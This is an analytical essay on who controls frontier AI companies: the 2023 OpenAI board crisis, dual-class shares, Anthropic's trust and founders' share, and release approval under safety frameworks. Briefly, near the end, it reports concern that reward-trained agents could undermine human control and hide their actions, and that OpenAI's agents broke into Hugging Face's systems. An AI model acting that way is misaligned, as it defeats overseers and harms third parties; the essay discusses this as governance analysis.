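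Altman and Brockman may have started some of this themselves. McCauley testified that the directors had heard that the two were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". In the New Yorker article, Altman recalled telling the people in his "war room" to relax, but added that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day.

Nobody has measured the thresholds of OpenAI's staff, and threatening to leave is much easier than leaving. Because the board gave in, nobody found out how many of those who signed would have gone to Microsoft.

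### Loyalty, money, Microsoft and the board's mistakes

Loyalty to Altman, the simplest explanation for the letter, does not fit two of its most important signatories, Murati and Sutskever, who had serious complaints about him. Murati distrusted Altman but wanted him to stay as chief executive because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", as she put it in testimony that Khaleej Times reported in *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever said he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Loyalty does fit Brockman's immediate resignation and the staff's demand for Altman by name when they could have asked for any capable leader.

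Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. After the dismissal, three former employees who had planned to sell told reporters that they no longer expected the sale to happen or thought the price would fall (Clark, Holmes and Victor, *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*). Once Altman returned, the sale was set to go ahead. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more. If the 770 employees had sold $1 billion of stock, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each, though some had far more shares than others and former employees were selling too.

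The share sale explains why an employee with no strong feelings about Altman might want him back. It doesn't explain a real willingness to leave as well, since a mass departure could have made the shares nearly worthless. An employee who cared mainly about the money had good reason to sign the letter and hope never to have to leave. Sutskever testified that he was not concerned about losing his own equity that Saturday, so money was not everyone's motive.

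Microsoft's job offer gave OpenAI's staff another place to work, and its executives commented on possible directors in messages sent while Altman was negotiating. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, admitted in court that he had objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in 2024. Musk's lawyers presented the messages as proof of Microsoft's influence over a board on which it had no formal role. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The timing also limits how much Microsoft's influence can explain Altman's return, because reports that the board wanted him back came two days before Microsoft announced his new job.

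The board's own mistakes made each of these pressures harder to resist. It asked employees to accept the loss of their chief executive, and perhaps of a large payment, but gave them only a short statement with no examples. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and Nadella said he never received one. The directors had also chosen an interim leader who did not support their decision. Sutskever blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience, and testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

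Sutskever kept his memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about his conduct, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Only four directors supported dismissal, so Altman needed to win back just one to block it. Telling Microsoft or senior staff in advance could have built support, but it would have risked a leak before the vote. A fuller public explanation might have exposed Murati as the source of much of the evidence.

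More openness might also not have been enough. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman and Sutskever had assembled it, yet both still supported his return. Ordinary employees knew much less, and some might have waited if they had seen examples. But an explanation alone could not have restored the share sale or cancelled Microsoft's offer. The directors would probably have needed a successor the staff trusted, and some assurance from investors, before they voted.

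### Altman's standing without his office

For a few days after the dismissal, no employee had to obey Altman, so any support he kept could not have come from legal authority. That support is still not clear evidence of charisma in Weber's sense, because even an employee who thought him an ordinary manager had practical reasons to want him back. By Monday he had a job offer that extended to the whole staff, and his return was the most likely way to rescue the share sale.

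Altman's charisma could also have helped him return through its effect on investors. If they valued OpenAI partly because they believed in him, his dismissal would have lowered the share price, and even employees who did not share that belief would have gained from his return. The experiments on charismatic appeals and investment make this plausible. But investors could also have been reacting to the turmoil and resignations that followed, which would have worried them whoever was in charge.

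The case is strong evidence that a board can have an undisputed right to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to replace one, but much weaker evidence that charisma was the reason. Personal loyalty may explain some of the first signatures, while the share sale, the job offer and the board's silence probably explain more of the later ones. So few employees refused to sign that counting signatures among large shareholders and among Altman's close colleagues would do little to separate money from loyalty. Comparing when each group signed would be more useful, especially who signed before Microsoft made its offer.

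## Founder control through shares, trusts and charters

Altman had no block of votes to protect him in November 2023, so his return depended on support from employees and investors. A founder who holds most of a company's votes doesn't need that support, because staff and shareholders who lose confidence in the founder have no way to remove them.

Fan and Nguyen describe how venture capital firms that fund startups usually receive board seats and special shares in return for their money. The firms often end up with most of the votes, which lets them replace the founder. A founder whom investors are competing to back can bargain for more control, typically through a dual-class share structure, in which some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than others.

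Investors accept shares with fewer votes because they trust the founder, or because they do not want to miss the investment. The founder keeps control of the votes even if investors later lose that trust, whereas charismatic authority in Weber's sense would end. In 2019, shareholders at Facebook, now Meta, voted on whether to replace Zuckerberg as chair with an independent director. Business Insider calculated that about 68% of the votes cast by outside investors supported the change. The proposal failed because Zuckerberg held a majority of all the votes.

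Share structures with more than one class of stock are becoming more common. In 2025, 41% of the companies that listed in the United States had one, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### The arithmetic of ten-vote shares

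Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 13 with ten votes each, and other shareholders own the remaining 87 with one vote each. The founder then has 130 of the 217 votes, or 59.9%. With this ten-to-one voting ratio, a founder who owns a fraction x of the shares has 10x/(1 + 9x) of the votes, which is half when x is one-eleventh.

| Founder's share of the company | Founder's share of the votes |
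|---|---|
| 2% | 16.9% |
| 5% | 34.5% |
| 9.1% | 50% |
| 13% | 59.9% |
| 20% | 71.4% |

Selling shares to raise money reduces the founder's voting power slowly. If the company sells 30 new one-vote shares, the founder's 130 votes are still 52.6% of the total, and the founder loses the majority once the company has sold 43. If the new shares have no votes, the founder keeps 59.9% of the votes however many the company sells.

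Ten-vote shares usually turn into one-vote shares when their owner sells them. The founder in the example could therefore sell nearly four of the 13 shares before losing the majority of votes. The same rule increases a founder's share of the votes when other holders of ten-vote shares sell. If early employees own 10 of the other 87 shares, also with ten votes each, the founder has only 42.3% of the votes. Once the employees sell, the founder has 59.9% without buying any shares.

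### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Meta closely matches the example. According to its 2025 proxy statement, the document companies send shareholders before the annual meeting, Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes with between 13% and 14% of the shares. Meta's board can dismiss him as chief executive by a majority vote, but he can replace the directors. He may not have to wait for an annual meeting to do so. Under the terms in Facebook's 2012 prospectus, shareholders can act by written consent as long as the shares with ten votes each hold a majority of the votes, so he could replace directors by giving his own written consent. Under the same prospectus, if he died, his shares would pass to whomever he had chosen.

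Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has three classes of stock, with ten votes, one vote and no votes per share. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held about 52% of the votes, according to Alphabet's annual report for 2024. Neither founder is Alphabet's chief executive. The board can dismiss the chief executive, and Page and Brin can replace the board if they vote together, but neither can do so alone.

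Hassabis has no comparable protection, because he co-founded DeepMind and not the company that owns it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking Google for a legal structure giving the laboratory more independence, but Google had refused. Despite their standing in the field, they could not get a legal right to that independence without Google's consent.

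Musk's position at xAI is the strongest of the three. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI before listing on the stock market in June 2026. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes when it published its prospectus, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026) reports that he owned 12.3% of the Class A shares, which have one vote each, and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which have ten. SpaceX then sold $75 billion of new stock, so his percentage of the votes has probably fallen a little.

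Musk's control of SpaceX depends more on his share of Class B stock than on his share of all the votes. Under the terms in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, Class B holders alone elect a majority of the board. Wang and Binnie reported for Reuters that only Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. If Class B shrank to 2% of the company's stock, it would carry only 16.9% of the ordinary votes, but whoever held most of it would still choose most of the directors and decide whether to remove Musk.

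Musk's control of SpaceX goes further than Zuckerberg's control of Meta. Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg, though he could then replace them, whereas Musk would remain SpaceX's chief executive even if every other director voted to remove him. Governance experts cited in Gujarat Samachar's *SpaceX IPO filing says only Elon Musk can remove Elon Musk* said that boards usually keep the formal power to remove a chief executive even when a founder has most of the votes.

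### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company did not consider this enough because the law permits such directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside its ordinary shareholders that has the right to appoint some of the company's directors.

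The trustees elect their own successors and serve one-year terms, as loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post from shortly before the company's listing. Four of the five seats were filled in October 2026. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic intends them to have no financial interest in the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, thought the trust still looked like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety.

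The trust holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, but it has no authority over strategy or daily management. Its majority also depends on the trustees filling the board seats they control. Before the listing, they had the right to choose four of seven directors, but one of the four resigned in May 2026 and they had not replaced him by early October. That left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. loops pointed out that the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. The vacancy therefore gave Amodei the casting vote on most questions.

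Who can overrule the trustees is disputed. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by people who had worked on the design, explained that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the trust, and that the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a sceptical forum post, stressed that shareholders could do this without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) called a similar investor power a "kill switch". As of October 2026, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders could not check the details.

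### Anthropic's founders' share

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed the following month, raising a record $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a further special share, called Class F, which belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that public investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

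Unlike ten-vote shares, Class F does not lose voting power when the founders sell stock or Anthropic issues more. Lichtenberg reported that each founder owned about 240 million shares, and that another block of 846.8 million was about 5% of the company. These figures imply that the seven founders together own roughly 10%. At ten votes a share, that would give them 52.6% of the votes, about what they have now. But each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them with 2% of the company. Ten-vote shares would then give them 16.9% of the votes, while Class F would still give them 50.1%.

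No single founder controls the share. Unless a majority of the seven founders agree on how to use it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's shares, so Amodei needs at least three of the other six to agree with him. This is a check on one person's judgment, but a weaker one if the others tend to defer to him. One of the six is his sister, Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported that she also sits on the committee that nominates directors. The stock exchange normally expects independent directors to do that job, but it exempts companies with a controlling shareholder, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

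The founders also gained some protection against the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule it. Employees other than the founders receive their own class of stock, with votes on a few limited matters. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to reverse a board decision. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's staff could do something similar by voting with the founders. This could protect the company from careless or captured trustees, but it could also protect Amodei from trustees who had good reason to want him removed.

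### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI instead uses a nonprofit to bind its leaders to a mission. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by its nonprofit, which it renamed the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. It also received a stake of about 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's. Altman received no shares in the restructuring, so he still has no shareholder votes to protect him from dismissal.

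The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, could have gone to court to stop the change. They agreed not to do so if OpenAI met several conditions. The foundation had to keep its sole right to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors had to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, had to remain a committee of the foundation, with a chair who does not sit on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI also promised to notify the attorneys general of significant changes to its governance.

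These conditions let public officials enforce OpenAI's promises, a check that Anthropic lacks. The officials could also relax the conditions. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School told Fortune that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked to change the agreement.

The foundation has its own conflict of interest. Its wealth is largely OpenAI stock, so a decision that lowers the company's value also reduces the money the foundation can give away. Anthropic's trustees do not face that trade-off because their special share has no economic value.

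Mostly the same people sit on the boards of the foundation and OpenAI Group, so if the foundation's directors used their right to replace OpenAI Group's directors, they would largely be replacing themselves. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, joined both in July.

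Dina took the appointments as a sign that OpenAI was preparing for the stock market. Adebayo Ogunlesi, a senior executive at the investment firm BlackRock, was already on a list of directors that The Information had published days earlier, so three of the ten directors now run or help run large financial companies. These three know how to oversee a business with enormous debts and commitments, but their background gives them no special ability to tell whether a safety test is good enough. The need to please new investors may also affect which risks the board spends its time on. However, banking regulators expect directors to challenge the chief executive about rare and very large losses, so these three may be more used to doing this than directors from technology companies.

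| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | The board | Zuckerberg |
| Alphabet | The board | Page and Brin, if they agree |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Class B holders, which means Musk | Class B holders choose a majority |
| Anthropic | The board | The trust chooses a majority, and normally the founders choose the rest |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group's board | The OpenAI Foundation |

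### Key-person risk

The more a company's structure depends on particular people, the more it would suffer if one of them left or could not act, a danger known as key-person risk. Public companies have to disclose such risks. In its annual report for 2023, Meta warned investors that Zuckerberg and some other managers took part in combat sports, extreme sports and recreational aviation, any of which could kill them.

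In its prospectus, Anthropic justified the founders' votes by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It was making a claim about their personal qualities and also admitting that it expects to be worse off without them. But the terms spread the risk among the founders, because Class F survives the departure of any four and lapses only when fewer than three have remained for 90 days. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile investor's takeover of the board, and the trust would still choose the majority. SpaceX's terms, by contrast, concern the removal of one named man.

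OpenAI has not had to explain itself publicly in this way. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported in June that the company had sent regulators a confidential draft prospectus. Dina's article gave 2027 as the earliest likely date for a listing.

### The case for founder control

Larry Page made the classic argument for founder control in a letter to investors when Google listed in 2004. He wrote that outside pressure tempts companies to sacrifice long-term opportunities to meet quarterly forecasts, and that the founders' votes would let Google resist it. Some evidence supports him. Lichtenberg cited Ritter's finding that technology companies listing with dual-class shares since 1980 did about 19 percentage points better than similar stocks in the three years after listing, while those with one class of shares did 2.4 points worse. But founders with the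 most promising companies are also best able to demand extra votes, so the shares may not have caused the difference.

An AI company that holds back a model loses revenue immediately and gains no visible benefit. Ordinary investors might reasonably replace directors who kept doing this, but they cannot replace a founder who holds a majority of the votes.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is the best evidence of restraint so far, but it came before the founders had their special share, Class F, so the share is not needed to explain it. The trust already had the right to choose most of the board, which meant investors could not easily have punished the directors. Class F adds control over the remaining seats and general shareholder votes, along with a large part of the power to overrule the trust. It may still help, particularly if hostile investors would otherwise use those votes to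 wear the company down.

Founders can also use their freedom from investors for purposes other than safety. Meta's virtual reality division has lost more than $60 billion since 2020, and Zuckerberg kept funding it when the share price collapsed in 2022. A chief executive without his voting control would probably have had to stop. Whether or not the spending was wise, the same control would let a founder release a model over everyone else's objections.

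A founder's control also does not guarantee that the mission will last. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped that status in 2024 without announcing it. Whoever has enough votes can change a promise in a charter, which is a good reason to give some of the votes to people other than the founder.

### Why the benefits may fade while the costs grow

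The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel made the best-known case against permanent founder control in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accept that a founder may be the best person to lead a company when it goes public, but argue that this becomes less likely every year as markets and technologies change and the founder ages. Their main example is Sumner Redstone, who at 92 still controlled the media company Viacom while people close to him argued in court over whether he was mentally competent.

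The costs grow because founders tend to sell shares while keeping control. A founder who owns 13% of a company bears 13 cents of every dollar that a bad decision costs it. A founder who owns 9.1%, the smallest stake that gives half the votes when the founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, bears about 9 cents. Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that as the stake shrinks, the founder has less reason to avoid decisions that hurt the other shareholders. The founder also has little reason to give up the structure, even if doing so would make the company more valuable, because most of the gain would go to other people.

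A small stake affects a founder's incentives on safety in two opposing ways. Suppose that shelving a dangerous model would reduce Anthropic's value by $10 billion. A founder with 1.4% of the company would lose $140 million, but only $28 million after giving away 80% of that stake. The smaller stake gives the founder less financial reason to release the model, but also less to lose if an accident ruined the company. The founder's decisions therefore depend more on their own values and judgment, and other people have fewer ways to influence the founder.

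Studies of company value mostly support Bebchuk and Kastiel. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared American dual-class companies with similar single-class companies. Relative to their assets, the dual-class companies were worth more when they listed, but their advantage shrank, and after about six to nine years they were worth less than the single-class companies. Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found a similar decline in value, and found that older dual-class companies also fell behind in profit margins, innovation and productivity. Ritter's favourable figures cover only the first three years after listing, so they do not conflict with either study.

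In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, presented his staff's study of 157 dual-class listings. Some had a sunset, a rule that ends the extra votes of one class of shares after a set time or event. Seven or more years after listing, companies whose founders had permanent control traded at a significant discount to those with a sunset. The companies had chosen their own rules, so the discount may have arisen because founders who agreed to a sunset were better at their jobs or more willing to listen.

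These are averages, and Alphabet and Meta are exceptions. Both are among the most valuable companies in the world, though they are many years past the age at which the typical dual-class company in these studies trades at a discount. Like the research on founders' performance, these studies measure only value to shareholders, not danger to everyone else.

Bebchuk and Kastiel would let dual-class shares expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders without ties to the founder voted to keep them. With a ten-year limit, Google's founders would have faced that vote in 2014 and Zuckerberg in 2022. An AI company can go from its first product to models that help find new attacks on cryptography much faster than that, so a limit based on time alone might take effect too late. It would also give control to ordinary investors, who have no particular duty to care about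 safety. At Anthropic, ending the founders' share would leave the trust with the most influence on the board, so the choice of trustees matters more the longer the company lasts.

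## Who approves the training and release of frontier models

Votes and charters determine who can replace a chief executive, but directors and shareholders rarely vote on a particular model. Frontier AI companies instead have safety frameworks, which are published rules for assessing dangerous capabilities and deciding whether to train or release a model. A good framework would state who must approve a training run or release before it can go ahead. OpenAI's framework names the chief executive, but some other companies' frameworks are much vaguer.

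### How OpenAI approves a release

In September 2026, OpenAI applied the 15 April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* to its Astra model. The framework covers three abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each ability has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well.

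The process starts with automated tests of the new model. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, although the framework does not specify which staff. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for deeper research, such as tests by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report describes how the harm could happen, what protections OpenAI plans and how well they work. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the protections.

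The final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. This decision includes accepting any risk that remains after the safeguards.

Leadership also appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and picks the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The group settles unclear cases about whether the framework covers a model, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations, so a chief executive who overruled it might have to explain this to the staff. But leadership can act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" or block a release, so the group's agreement does not count as a second approval.

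The board can reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. These powers are weaker than a required approval because the framework lets a release go ahead if the directors do nothing. In the earlier example, a second judge who had to approve every release cut the share of dangerous releases that got through from 20% to 4%. If that judge reviewed only half of the releases in time, the share would be 12%.

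OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. The framework names no special approver for this exception, so the chief executive's ordinary authority seems to cover it. The chief executive also decides on changes to the framework after the group makes a recommendation, so the same person can both apply the rules and rewrite them unless the board steps in.

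### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, the fifth version in less than five months. Under the 2025 versions, staff reported on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, then decided together whether to go ahead. If they decided to proceed, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting on the decision. Anthropic describes its current governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones.

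Requiring a second person's approval is a better check than requiring only their advice, but its value depends on how independent that person is. In October 2024, Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, one of its seven co-founders, its Responsible Scaling Officer. A co-founder has standing of his own and may find it easier than an employee to contradict Amodei, but he may also share the assumptions that led both of them to start the company.

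The February 2026 revision, version 3.0, changed what the signatories have to decide. Under the old policy, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a fixed threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor reported that the company dropped this pledge in favour of more flexible responses, and that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, in which it explains whether it believes the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks. That judgment depends much more on who makes it than the old threshold did, which would have limited any chief executive.

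The revision also requires both the board and the trust to approve any decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Marginal risk is the extra danger a model adds when other companies' models already exist. If the chance of a catastrophe is 5% without a new model and 5.1% with it, the marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points, which can look acceptable even when 5% does not. Ten companies that reasoned this way could together add a full percentage point.

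OpenAI's exception for competition raises much the same issue, but OpenAI requires a public announcement, whereas Anthropic requires the consent of two bodies. The trust's separate consent is particularly useful because Amodei can have the casting vote when the board is evenly split.

Version 3.2, from April 2026, let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. It also requires Anthropic to brief the trustees regularly. These changes give the trustees better information but do not require their consent to an ordinary release. In Anthropic's latest *Risk Report* (2026), from August, the company's own model, Claude, also reviews the assessment. Claude may catch errors that people missed, but it is not a disinterested reviewer, because the report assesses whether models like it are dangerous.

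The policy is also unusually direct about the danger of a powerful chief executive. It recommends that once AI can automate research, companies should restrict what employees can do with their internal models, "up to and including the company's CEO". But this is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

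The other three companies' 2025 frameworks give less detail about who decides. Under Google DeepMind's September version, an internal governance body must accept a safety case (a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable) before general release. Under Meta's February version, a leadership team can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more protections. xAI's August version makes "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers but is less clear about who gives the final approval.

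| Company | Framework | Who advises | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Staff, and outside reviewers for some reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust if marginal risk is part of the case |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance body |
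| Meta | February 2025 | Research and product teams, and other reviewers | A leadership team |
| xAI | August 2025 | Risk owners | Not clearly stated |

The entry for Anthropic's decision-makers combines the 2025 procedure with the check added in 2026.

Vague wording in a framework has different effects at different companies. Hassabis has superiors at Alphabet who could overrule him, however the framework is worded. At Meta and xAI, the founders control most of the votes, so it is hard to see who could insist on a stricter reading than theirs.

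### A study of twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compares twelve companies' safety frameworks with standard practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria, grouped under risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction and governance. Each score comes with supporting quotations, reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

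The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and such a company would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. If so, the rules on who makes decisions are among the easiest parts of these frameworks to improve.

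Only three of the twelve companies had oversight by a board-level risk committee. OpenAI scored 90% on this item and Anthropic 25%. Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI on having an executive in charge of risk, with 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Three other companies scored 25% for related roles, and the median was zero. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues concluded that the companies keep a lot of discretion over important decisions. Most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and don't specify who makes the final decision or can veto it. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. If a framework only requires risk to be reduced "sufficiently", one executive could approve a model despite a chance of disaster that another would find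 unacceptable.

The study measured whether a company had written a commitment down, not whether the commitment was good or the company kept it, and the scoring required subjective judgment. OpenAI's 90% therefore shows that its rules provide for a board committee, but not that the committee has ever changed a release.

Later changes would probably raise Anthropic's 25%, because its board now has to approve some decisions. The increase might be modest, since the trust is not a committee of the board and neither the trust nor the board has to approve ordinary releases. Anthropic's scores for treating risk would probably fall because it dropped its pledge to pause. In September 2026, OpenAI was still using the framework that the study had scored, so its 90% should stand. The attorneys general have also made OpenAI's committee harder to abolish, which the score does not reflect.

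### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and OpenAI (2025) described the committee's job as overseeing major model releases. Altman was one of its first members but left that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman's departure removed a conflict of interest, because he would otherwise have helped review his own decisions.

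The Preparedness Framework lets the committee review decisions but gives the full board the power to reverse them. The October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general goes further and lets the committee halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This matters because a committee that could act only on failed tests could not halt a release when the tests missed a danger.

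Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the committee has used this power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for a delay until OpenAI had dealt with a problem, but he would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it. This is a little harsh, because the prospect of a review can lead staff to fix a problem before the committee sees it. Even so, the committee could publish how many releases it has delayed without revealing anything about the models.

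Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and the committee in September 2026. He previously led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and later headed safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so he has served on the oversight bodies of both companies.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He presented these figures as a rough statement of his beliefs, not the output of a model. Together they imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years if no such loss of control happens earlier.

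Christiano had two main reasons for concern. First, he thought AI might soon be able to do all the work of AI researchers, perhaps within months and perhaps only after several years. Improved systems could then help build better ones, and he thought six months of this might bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. Second, he worried that companies train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they had done. He saw recent incidents as evidence that this risk was no longer just theoretical.

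Christiano joined because he believed that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. He wrote that developers could improve safeguards, slow down where necessary and share evidence about risk on their own, but that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would also require governments to coordinate. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

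His presence makes it harder to call the committee uninformed or complacent. But the published rules give powers to the committee and the board, not to individual members, so he has to persuade other directors before he can stop anything. He also has no numerical threshold for judging whether OpenAI has reduced a risk "sufficiently".

### What happened when a model reached the Critical threshold

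OpenAI's rules faced their hardest known test in August 2026, soon after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion only the night before. It then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, while other work continued.

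Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has to halt development of a model with Critical cyber abilities until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Continuing some of the work on Astra complied with this rule only if the new safeguards met that standard. The framework would leave that judgment to Altman or someone he had designated, but the announcement does not identify who made it. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. Instead, on 18 August it promised a revision, and two weeks later it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical under the existing framework.

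OpenAI's 18 August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

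OpenAI also gave some employees a way to stop work without waiting for the chief executive. When the new monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This default is the opposite of the one for releases, which go ahead unless the board intervenes. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

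### The call to slow down

In September 2026, within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the industry had to slow the improvement of its most capable models. Rosenbacke and colleagues record that, in reply, Altman agreed, Musk wrote, "Dario is right," and Hassabis thought the direction was right but said the details still needed work.

The leaders agreed more about the problem than about what their own companies would do. Amodei and Altman both promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, but neither promise required slower training or releases. Musk's three words did not commit xAI, although he could have committed it more easily than any of the others could commit their companies. Hassabis's caution may partly reflect his need for Alphabet's support for a major change of pace.

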